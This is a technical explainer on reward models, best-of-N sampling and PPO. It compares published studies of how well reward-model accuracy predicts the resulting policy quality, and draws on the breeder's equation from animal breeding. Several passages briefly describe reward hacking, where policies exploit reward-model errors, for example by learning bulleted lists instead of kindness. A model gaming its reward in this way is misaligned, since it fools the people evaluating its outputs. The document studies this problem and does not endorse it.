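# Why reward-model accuracy predicts gains under light selection but not under strong optimization

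## Reward models, best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's output and gives the output a single numerical score for quality. People can compare thousands of answers but cannot rate every answer a training run produces, so developers fit the reward model to human comparisons and use its scores for the rest. Reward models became widely known as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. Researchers call the language model being improved the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. They call the reward model's score the proxy reward and call the quality they actually want the gold reward.

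Before using a reward model, developers usually test its accuracy, which is how often it gives the highest score to the output that really is the best. Accuracy is a good guide to how well the model will work in best-of-N sampling, where developers draw several outputs from a fixed policy and keep the one with the top score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and the quality of the chosen answers across 113 reward models. When developers instead trained the same starting policy against the scores by reinforcement learning, accuracy gave only a rough signal of how good the result would be. One possible explanation for the difference comes from animal and plant breeding, where people routinely select on one trait to change another.

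### How developers train a reward model

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which an annotator sees one prompt with two outputs and marks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The label records the preference but not the reason. GPT-4's answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and from this pair alone a reward model could learn to reward any of those features.

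To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each output gets a score r, and the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose an untuned reward model gives GPT-4's answer 1.5 and Flan-T5's answer 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers GPT-4's answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training minimizes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's recorded choice. If the judge chose GPT-4's answer, the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, it would be 1.31. Widening the original gap to 3 would raise the predicted probability to 95% and reduce the loss to 0.05. Adding a constant to every score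 changes neither the probabilities nor the losses, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt.

The reward model is normally a language model too. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that returns a single number. The score depends only on the model's internal summary of the prompt and output, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. The judgements used for training can also come from a language model instead of people. In one of the two datasets that Malik and colleagues used for training, GPT-4o judged the 270,000 comparisons.

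### How they measure accuracy

Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model ranks the better output first. With two outputs per prompt, random scoring would get 50%. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct output and three wrong ones, so random scoring would get 25% on those prompts.

Results from the two formats are therefore not comparable. If the scores of right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width (a simplification), a reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly will pick the one right output from four about 61% of the time. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average on the successor to RewardBench than on the original, which uses pairs. The change of format could explain much of this drop, although the newer prompts are also harder.

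Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a right answer that beats a wrong one by 0.01 counts as much as one that beats it by 5. In one of the six domains in *RewardBench 2*, where prompts have several correct answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"), the grade also reflects the size of the gaps between scores. The source of the test answers matters too. Those in *RewardBench 2* come from 20 language models and some human writers, so a policy that a developer wants to improve may write quite differently from any of them.

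### Best-of-N sampling

The simpler use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy generates N outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so each new prompt again requires N generations from the same distribution. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the method as widely used but open to reward hacking, where outputs get high scores because of the reward model's mistakes.

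Best-of-N changes the distribution of outputs the user sees without changing the policy's weights. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact form of the new distribution. If F is the probability that one draw from the policy scores no higher than a given output, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-N returns that output with probability Fᴺ − (F⁻)ᴺ, assuming no two outputs tie. With N = 16, the chance that the winner comes from the policy's top-scoring 1% is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The formula also implies that best-of-N makes an output at most N times as likely as it was under the policy. An output that the policy produces with probability one in a billion therefore has at most a 16-in-a-billion chance under best-of-16, however high its score.

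### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a loop with these steps:

1. The current policy generates outputs for a batch of prompts, often several per prompt.
2. The reward model scores every output.
3. The training program converts each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the output did than expected.
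4. It adjusts the policy's weights, making outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The updated policy generates the next batch.

Each output y to a prompt x changes the weights θ in proportion to A ∇ log π(y|x). The gradient is the direction of change that makes y more probable, and the advantage A scales the change and reverses it when A is negative.

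The common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate an output's expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional model to predict it. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each output's score with the average score of the other outputs to the same prompt. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the whole group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four outputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best one has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 under RLOO and (6 − 3)/1.87, or about 1.6, under GRPO.

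PPO and GRPO also limit the size of each step. Once a batch has made a token (a word or piece of a word) more likely by some fraction, such as 20%, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective. But the limit is relative to the policy that generated the current batch, not to the one training started from. Ten increases of 20% multiply a token's probability by about six, and a run often goes through thousands of batches.

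The reward model normally stays fixed during reinforcement learning. By the hundredth batch, it is scoring outputs from a policy that training has already updated 99 times using its scores, whereas best-of-N sampling leaves the policy unchanged.

### How far each method moves the policy

Researchers measure how far optimization has moved the outputs from where they began, the optimization pressure, by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution π and a starting distribution π₀ it is

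$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical distributions have a divergence of 0. OpenAI explained in a 2022 post on optimizing proxy objectives that if someone keeps drawing outputs until one falls in some subset, the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of that subset's probability. Accepting only the top 1% of outputs therefore gives a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats.

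For best-of-N, the standard value for the KL divergence from the base model is log N − (N − 1)/N. Best-of-N is similar to sampling only from the top 1/N of the base model's outputs, which would give log N. The value is a little lower because the best of N samples sometimes falls outside the top 1/N.

| N | log N | (N − 1)/N | KL divergence (nats) | Equivalent to insisting on the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
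| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 1 in 1.9 |
| 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 | 1 in 370 |

Going from 16 samples to 1,000 takes more than 60 times as much compute and adds only about 4 nats of KL divergence from the original policy. At large N, each doubling of N adds 0.69 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N and the original policy is an upper bound. They show that it isn't always exact with a policy that has two equally likely outputs. As N grows, best-of-N almost always returns the better output, and the divergence never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is close when the policy is unlikely to produce the same output twice in N draws, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers but a bad one for yes-or-no answers.

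In reinforcement learning, KL divergence often enters the objective as well. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, compare its probabilities with those of the current one, and subtract a penalty from the reward:

$$\text{reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Malik and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main PPO runs. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the total is 1. With β at 0.05, a score advantage of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one output over another by e¹⁰, roughly 22,000. PPO only approximates this optimum, and a run may stop well short of it. Still, the penalty discourages movement away from the starting policy without setting a limit comparable to that of best-of-N, which can multiply an output's probability by at most N. Lambert notes that many developers now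 leave the penalty out when training on reasoning problems, where a program can often check the answer.

Reinforcement learning generally moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N does. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the gold reward began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence. KL divergence is an imperfect scale for comparing the two methods, because best-of-N gains more improvement per nat at small divergences. Two policies at the same distance from the start can therefore differ in quality and in other ways.

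### Some terms from breeding

In breeding, a trait is anything measurable about an animal or plant, such as body weight. A population is the group from which the breeder picks parents, and their offspring make up the next generation. The base population is the population before selection began.

Selection can build only on heritable differences, not on those caused by food, luck or a shared tank. *Genetic evaluation of a selective breeding program for common carp Cyprinus carpio* attributes 17% of the variation in body weight to heritable differences and another 16% to effects common to full siblings. Progress can therefore be modest. In the fourth generation, the selected fish averaged 2,154 grams, against 2,085 for a control group.

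The trait a breeder wants is often hard to measure, so it is easier to select on a different one. The resulting change in the unselected trait is called the correlated response. Wheat breeders who selected for heavier grains also got wider ones, according to *Grain number and grain yield distribution along the spike remain stable*. Correlated responses can be large. In ducks selected for fertility, *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility* records a genetic gain in the selected trait equal to 103% of its starting average, and gains of 79% to 116% in three unselected traits.

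Whether indirect selection works depends on the genetic correlation, which is the correlation between the heritable parts of two traits in a given population. It can differ from the correlation measured in live animals. *Genetic analysis of digital image derived morphometric traits of black tiger shrimp* reports a genetic correlation of 0.99 between body weight and body length, so selecting on weight should change length about as much as selecting on length directly. Another body measure had a correlation of 0.05 with weight in the live animals but a genetic correlation of −0.63. The genetic estimate predicts that selecting for higher weight will reduce that measure, although a breeder relying on the live-animal correlation would expect little or no change.

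None of these studies concerns language models, so applying their terms here is an inference from how the methods work. The population is the set of outputs a policy would produce for a prompt, and proxy reward, gold reward and length are traits of those outputs. Best-of-N selects once from the base population and produces no new generation from the winner. In reinforcement learning, each pass through the loop is a generation, and the heritable variation is the part of the differences between outputs that the weight update carries into the next batch. The comparison is weakest for inheritance, because a shrimp gets its genes from two parents, while a weight update changes parameters that all outputs share and can raise the probability of outputs the policy has never produced.

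## How well accuracy predicts the gain from each use

Malik and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two uses by running best-of-N and reinforcement learning from the same starting policy. Accuracy predicted the best-of-N results well. Its correlation with the reinforcement learning results can range from strongly positive to strongly negative, depending on which reward models are included. Other researchers have found a smaller gap between the two uses, and one small experiment found a slight difference in the opposite direction.

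### The RewardBench 2 experiments

The starting policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. For best-of-N, Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests, which covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual recall, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models picked one answer per prompt, and the researchers graded that answer as the policy's response. The resulting 0.87 is a Pearson correlation, which ranges from −1 (all points on a falling straight line) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (all points on a rising one).

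The result was so clear partly because the policy was fairly weak. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger policies, but these got so many of their 16 answers right that the reward model's choice mattered less. Accuracy may therefore predict best-of-N performance less well when a strong model is answering easy questions.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used PPO with 17 reward models. All of them used the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. The prompts came from the Tulu 3 preference data, and the learning rate started at 3 × 10⁻⁷ and fell linearly. For each reward model, the researchers tried several training settings and reported results for the best copy of the policy saved at any point in training. They averaged its scores over nine tests, on which the starting policy scored 54.1.

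| Reward models | Number | Accuracy (%) | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, decent to good | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

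The best-of-16 and PPO scores average different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

The nine decent-to-good reward models differ in accuracy by almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained on them differ by only 1.2. The least accurate of the nine, at 49.8%, produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the most accurate, at 68.5%, produced one that scored 59.8. All nine policies came close to the 60.3 that the Tulu developers had reached with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Malik and colleagues note that reward models of different accuracy had also produced similar results in earlier PPO experiments.

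Accuracy does matter when it is very low. Malik and colleagues deliberately made bad reward models by training them on flipped preferences, with the worse answer labeled as better. The least accurate of these picked the right answer only 6% of the time, far below chance, and PPO against it lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0.

The most surprising results came from the three reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the highest accuracy of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16, yet PPO against them raised the policy's score by at most 2.3 points, compared with at least 5.4 for the nine decent-to-good Tulu-based ones. A deliberately bad reward model with 41% accuracy did as well under PPO as a Llama-based one with almost 70%. The mismatch in lineage doesn't look large, since Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT come from the same base model and differ only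 in their later training. Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty, β = 0.0325 instead of 0.05, and the shortfall remained.

Mismatched prompts had a smaller effect. Two Tulu-based reward models were trained only on the Skywork preference data, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. The resulting policies gained 2.9 and 4.4 points.

Accuracy on another benchmark wouldn't have predicted the gains much better. Across the 17 reward models, accuracy on *RewardBench 2* correlates at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on four other test sets, and the Llama-based models rank at or near the top of all of them.

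### How the choice of reward models changes the correlation

Malik and colleagues published the scores of all 17 reward models, so we can see how much the result depends on the selection. The correlations below are calculated from those scores and don't appear in their paper.

| Reward models included | Number | Accuracy and best-of-16 | Accuracy and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
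| All except the worst one | 16 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| All except the three deliberately bad ones | 14 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| Matched to the policy, including the bad ones | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Matched to the policy, decent to good | 9 | 0.71 | −0.26 |

Across all 17 reward models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.72 with PPO results. Removing the single worst reward model, which nobody would use in practice, cuts this to 0.21 but hardly changes the correlation for best-of-16. Removing all three bad reward models makes the PPO correlation strongly negative, mostly because the five mismatched reward models combine high accuracy with poor PPO results. Among the 12 matched reward models, accuracy predicts PPO results almost as well as it predicts best-of-16 results.

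Much of this is restriction of range: a correlation weakens when the sample covers only a narrow part of the scale. Suppose a university admits only applicants with top exam scores. Exam scores might predict grades well across all applicants but badly among admitted students, whose scores are nearly the same. Other influences on grades, such as health or effort, still vary as much among admitted students, so they account for most of the differences in grades.

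If the underlying relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, a standard formula gives the size of the effect. Let r be the correlation in the full group and u the standard deviation of accuracy in the narrow group divided by its standard deviation in the full group. The correlation in the narrow group should then be

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

The standard deviation of accuracy is 19 points across the 12 matched reward models but only 6 across the nine decent-to-good ones, so u is about 0.31. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 for best-of-16 and 0.50 for PPO, and the actual correlations are 0.71 and −0.26. Restriction of range therefore accounts for the whole drop in the best-of-16 correlation but only part of the drop in the PPO correlation.

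The rest of the PPO drop probably occurs because the relationship is not the straight line assumed. PPO results rise steeply as accuracy goes from very poor to mediocre, then flatten out, leaving very little for accuracy to predict.

Nine reward models are also too few to measure either correlation precisely. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.09 to 0.93 for best-of-16 and −0.79 to 0.49 for PPO. The best-of-16 correlation depends heavily on one reward model, which had both the lowest accuracy and the worst best-of-16 score. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.35. So even for best-of-16, these data are weak evidence that accuracy can be used to distinguish good reward models from slightly better ones.

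Which row of the table is most relevant depends on the developer's decision. The wide range matters when deciding whether a reward model is usable at all, and the narrow range when choosing among the top entries on a leaderboard. Developers making the second choice will often be looking at reward models from other lineages too.

### A controlled test with noisy labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, removed several of these complications. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. The reward models and the policy all started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which rules out differences in lineage. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured accuracy as the proxy's agreement with the gold reward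 model on the original RewardBench data.

They measured success as the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy, divided by the gain from optimizing the gold reward directly with the same settings. If optimizing the gold reward directly raises the gold reward by 2 points and optimizing the proxy raises the gold reward by 1, the ratio is 0.5. They ran PPO with no KL penalty.

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between rankings instead of raw values) of 0.75 with success in best-of-N and 0.61 with success in PPO. This gap is much smaller than the largest ones in *RewardBench 2*, but it is consistent. When they compared accuracy and results within each category of prompt, the correlation was always higher for best-of-N.

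| Prompt category | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Hard chat | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 |

The gap nearly disappeared when the accuracy test used only answers from the policy's own starting model. The correlations were then 0.64 for best-of-N and 0.65 for PPO. The gap closed mostly because the best-of-N correlation fell, so on-policy testing did little to improve the prediction for PPO. A test with five answers per prompt gave 0.66 for best-of-N and 0.67 for PPO. These two tests alone give no reason to think that accuracy predicts the gain from one use better than the other.

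Wen and colleagues sorted many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built separate accuracy tests from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy on comparisons between middling and poor answers best predicted best-of-N results, while accuracy on comparisons between very good and middling answers best predicted PPO results. They attribute this difference to PPO's more aggressive optimization, which moves the policy to higher-ranked outputs, so mistakes near the top of the ranking do more damage. This explanation seems right. A single overall accuracy figure therefore mixes comparisons relevant to best-of-N with comparisons relevant to PPO.

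In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified model of reinforcement learning, reward-model mistakes about outputs the policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on training. Some mistakes even help. For example, if a policy often gives half-right answers and rarely gives fully right ones, training on perfectly accurate rewards can get stuck on the half-right answers, because they are common and better than average. A reward model that wrongly scores them as worthless would be less accurate but could get the policy to the right answers sooner. When Shang and colleagues weighted ranking mistakes by their expected harm, the new measures usually predicted training results better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

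The 90 pairs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues come from only ten reward models, so they contain much less independent information than 90 separate experiments would. The proxies also all have the same kind of flaw, which is noise from random label flips. Real reward models often have systematic preferences, for example for long answers or bulleted lists, that a policy can learn to exploit.

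### Equal accuracy and opposite results

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give the starkest example of accuracy failing to predict reinforcement learning. They used generative reward models, which are language models that read two answers, write out an assessment and then name the better one. Two of these judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost identical accuracy on three sets of paired comparisons:

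| Test set | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, converted to pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Human preferences from Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The researchers then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against each judge with PPO. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed reference answer from another model. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise, and answers much longer than the reference also got −1. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on outside tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding, and instruction following, but the scores of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on these tests.

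Lai and colleagues trace the difference to what they call spurious correctness, where a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and includes a bulleted list of advice, and the other is cold and clinical. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer but explains that the bulleted list makes it easier to scan. This verdict counts as fully correct when accuracy is measured, but a policy trained against such a judge could learn to write bulleted lists without learning to be kind.

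Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each comparison, then checked whether the judge's explanation identified the same deciding factors. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. The difference was similar or larger on the other two test sets. Gemini's decisions agreed well with those of human annotators on 53 examples (an F1 score of 0.90).

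They also counted how often a judge was right in both its verdict and its reasons, and called this the fidelity score. Across the judges they used for training, it correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the resulting policy. Accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. But the accuracy figures depend a great deal on the one collapse. The paper prints final policy scores for six other judges, and a new calculation over those six gives these correlations with average policy score:

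| Test set | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2, converted to pairs | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score is still the better predictor, but accuracy looks like a much better one here than it did before. Neither column is strong evidence, because there are only six judges and two of them were trained specifically to raise their fidelity. A judge's written explanation also may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

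The collapse itself is harder to dismiss, and a developer could not have predicted it from RRM-32B's accuracy. Accuracy was also uninformative on the plateau in *RewardBench 2*, but the choice there was harmless because a developer could pick any of nine reward models and get a good policy. Here, two judges that looked interchangeable led to very different policies.

### Tests that show a small gap or none

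*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognize answers that suit a particular user. It used six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, for best-of-16 and for PPO without a KL penalty. Accuracy predicted the PPO results slightly better than the best-of-16 results, with Spearman correlations of 0.37 and 0.26 respectively.

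That difference arises because the fourth and fifth reward models swap places between the two uses; the other four keep the same ranks. Both correlations are low mainly because of one reward model, internlm2-1.8b, which was by far the least accurate but still came second in both uses. Without it, the correlations, also newly calculated here, rise to 0.70 for best-of-16 and 0.90 for PPO. Six reward models are too few to draw firm conclusions from these correlations.

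The raw scores from Ma and colleagues are more informative than the correlations. Before any optimization, the policy's average score for meeting users' individual needs was 0.14. Best-of-16 raised it to between 0.18 and 0.23 with all six reward models. After PPO with the same models, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.33. The largest gain was bigger under PPO, but two of the models left the policy scoring lower than it had before optimization.

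Accuracy can also predict the results of reinforcement learning well when the test resembles the task. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a test of knowledge and values across ten cultures. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO against 17 reward models and evaluated the trained policies on multilingual cultural tasks. Accuracy on their test explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results (a correlation above 0.77), while accuracy on a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10%. Both calculations used the same reward models and trained policies.

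Accuracy doesn't always predict the gain from best-of-N either. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, reports that retraining a reward model on checked outputs from the policy made it better at selecting captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on up to 32 answers per prompt and found that many began choosing worse code as the number of answers increased.

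Frick and colleagues were among the first to compare reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of language models trained using them. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 human preferences and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 automatically graded answers. They trained language models with several reward models and had people vote on the resulting models on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

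That finding is often relevant to choosing a reward model, but it is weaker evidence about strong optimization. Lai and colleagues point out that the training method was DPO, which learns from a fixed set of examples. Under PPO, a policy can find and exploit the reward model's mistakes during training. Frick and colleagues argue that sampling 32 answers per prompt moves the output distribution about as far as PPO does. But the standard formula gives about 2.5 nats for best-of-32, compared with about 10 in OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs.

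### How large the gap is

Accuracy predicts gains from PPO less well than gains from best-of-N, but the size of the difference varies. The strongest evidence is the collapse under RRM-32B and the lineage effect in *RewardBench 2*, where the reward models that did best in best-of-16 did badly in PPO. In the cleanest comparison, by Wen and colleagues, the difference is 0.14 on the standard test data and close to zero on some other test data. Accuracy probably predicts PPO gains only somewhat less well than best-of-N gains when the reward models match the policy and vary widely in quality. It may not predict PPO gains at all among good reward models or across lineages.

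The way researchers pick checkpoints could make the gap look larger or smaller. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs. If a policy improves and then deteriorates, that checkpoint comes from before the decline. Two reward models could then get the same PPO score even if a policy can train against one of them for much longer before it deteriorates. This would help to produce a plateau, and it would lower the correlation if more accurate reward models can be optimized for longer. On the other hand, reporting only the best checkpoint hides failures that a developer without good outside tests would run into. Lai and colleagues saw the collapse because they followed their policies throughout training.

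The policy, its training prompts or the tests could be causing the saturation, rather than the reward models. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained on one set of prompts may be able to gain only about six points on these nine tests, whichever decent reward model it learns from. With a stronger policy or harder tests, the nine reward models might again produce different gains.

In these experiments, going from best-of-16 to PPO both increases the optimization pressure and replaces a single round of selection with many. Either change could weaken the link between accuracy and results. Separating their effects requires predicting how much a single round of selection should gain from a reward model of a given quality.

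## One round of selection: correlated response and best-of-N

Breeders have a formula for the gain from one round of selection. Jay Lush, an American animal breeder, popularized it in 1937, and parts of it go back to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903. A version of it gives the expected gain from best-of-N, which depends on the number of outputs, how much they vary in quality, and how strongly proxy reward correlates with gold reward. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation can be calculated from accuracy.

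### The breeder's equation

Suppose a breeder weighs every animal in a population and lets only the heaviest reproduce. The selection differential S is the average weight of the chosen parents minus the average of the whole population. The response R is the average weight of the offspring minus that same population average. The breeder's equation connects the two:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here h² is the heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that comes from differences parents pass on.

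*Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a chapter of Walsh and Lynch's textbook on selection, derives the equation as a regression. Write an animal's weight as z = μ + A + E, where μ is the population average, A is the breeding value (the part it passes on) and E is everything else, such as food and luck. The breeder can measure z but not A. The slope of the best straight-line guess of A from z is the covariance of A and z divided by the variance of z. If A and E are uncorrelated, that covariance equals the variance of A, so the slope is σ²_A/σ²_z, which is h². An animal that weighs z − μ more than average therefore has an expected breeding value of h²(z − μ). Averaging this over the chosen parents gives h²S. Offspring inherit the average of their parents' breeding values, so h²S is also the response.

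In one of the chapter's examples, the population averages 30, the heritability is 0.3, and the five chosen parents measure 45, 40, 35, 33 and 32. Their average is 37, so S is 7 and the expected response is 2.1. The other 4.9 units of the parents' advantage came from causes they don't pass on.

S depends on both how variable the population is and how selective the breeder is. Dividing S by the trait's standard deviation σ_z gives the selection intensity, i. For a normally distributed trait, breeding from the top 25% gives an intensity of 1.27, and breeding from the top 5% gives 2.06. Since S = iσ_z and σ_A = hσ_z, the breeder's equation becomes R = i h σ_A.

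### Selecting on one trait to change another

Now let X be the trait the breeder selects on and Y the trait the breeder wants. Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, a set of course notes on selection for several traits, adds one more regression. Selection on X changes the average breeding value for X by i h_X σ_{A,X}. The expected change in the breeding value for Y is this amount times the slope of Y's breeding values on X's, which is r_G σ_{A,Y}/σ_{A,X}. Multiplying the two gives the correlated response:

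$$CR_Y = i \, h_X \, r_G \, \sigma_{A,Y}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CR_Y | change in the average of Y among the offspring |
| i | selection intensity on X |
| h_X | square root of the heritability of X |
| r_G | genetic correlation, between breeding values for X and for Y |
| σ_{A,Y} | standard deviation of breeding values for Y |

Breeders call the correlation measured in live animals the phenotypic correlation, r_P. It mixes the genetic correlation with r_E, the correlation between the parts of the two traits that animals don't pass on:

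$$r_P = r_G h_X h_Y + r_E \sqrt{(1 - h_X^2)(1 - h_Y^2)}$$

The phenotypic correlation determines how the chosen parents differ from the rest of their generation, and the genetic correlation determines how their offspring differ. The study of black tiger shrimp mentioned earlier, *Genetic analysis of digital image derived morphometric traits of black tiger shrimp*, has enough data to compare the two, from 5,308 shrimp with 64 fathers and 54 mothers. The table below shows the changes, in standard deviations of each trait, if a farmer picks parents that are one standard deviation heavier than average. The parents' changes follow from the phenotypic correlations. The offspring's changes are the study's predictions, except for weight, where the figure is the heritability.

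| Trait | Heritability | Difference in chosen parents | Genetic correlation with weight | Predicted change in offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Body length | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| Tail depth | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Abdomen as a share of body | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Front-to-back ratio | 0.08 | −0.19 | −0.48 | −0.08 |
| Condition factor | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.63 | −0.09 |

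Length should respond slightly more than weight, even though the farmer selects on weight, because length is more heritable. Condition factor, which is weight divided by the cube of length, has a negative genetic correlation with weight, but a positive environmental correlation of 0.16 hides it in the live animals. Multiplying the parents' difference in condition factor by its heritability would therefore predict a tiny increase instead of a decrease, a shortcut Walsh warns against.

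### Why heritability drops out of best-of-N

Best-of-N gives the user the selected output itself rather than its offspring, like a farmer who picks the heaviest shrimp to eat instead of to breed. The output's quality doesn't change between scoring and delivery. The relevant effect is therefore the one among the selected parents, which depends only on the phenotypic correlation. *Visualizing Genetic Constraints* (Gaydos, Heckman and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example. If tall individuals can't reproduce, those that do will be lighter than average as well as shorter, because height and weight are positively correlated.

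With proxy reward as X and gold reward as Y, let ρ be their correlation across the policy's outputs to a prompt, and σ_Y the standard deviation of gold reward across those outputs. If the relationship is a straight line, an output whose proxy reward is k standard deviations above average has an expected gold reward kρσ_Y above average. Best-of-N picks outputs that are i standard deviations above average on proxy reward, so

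$$\text{expected gain in gold reward} = i \, \rho \, \sigma_Y$$

The equation is standard, but applying it to language models is an inference. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives the same product of intensity, correlation and standard deviation as the general form of the breeder's equation. Breeders call this correlation the "accuracy" of selection, which is different from a reward model's accuracy, the share of comparisons it ranks correctly.

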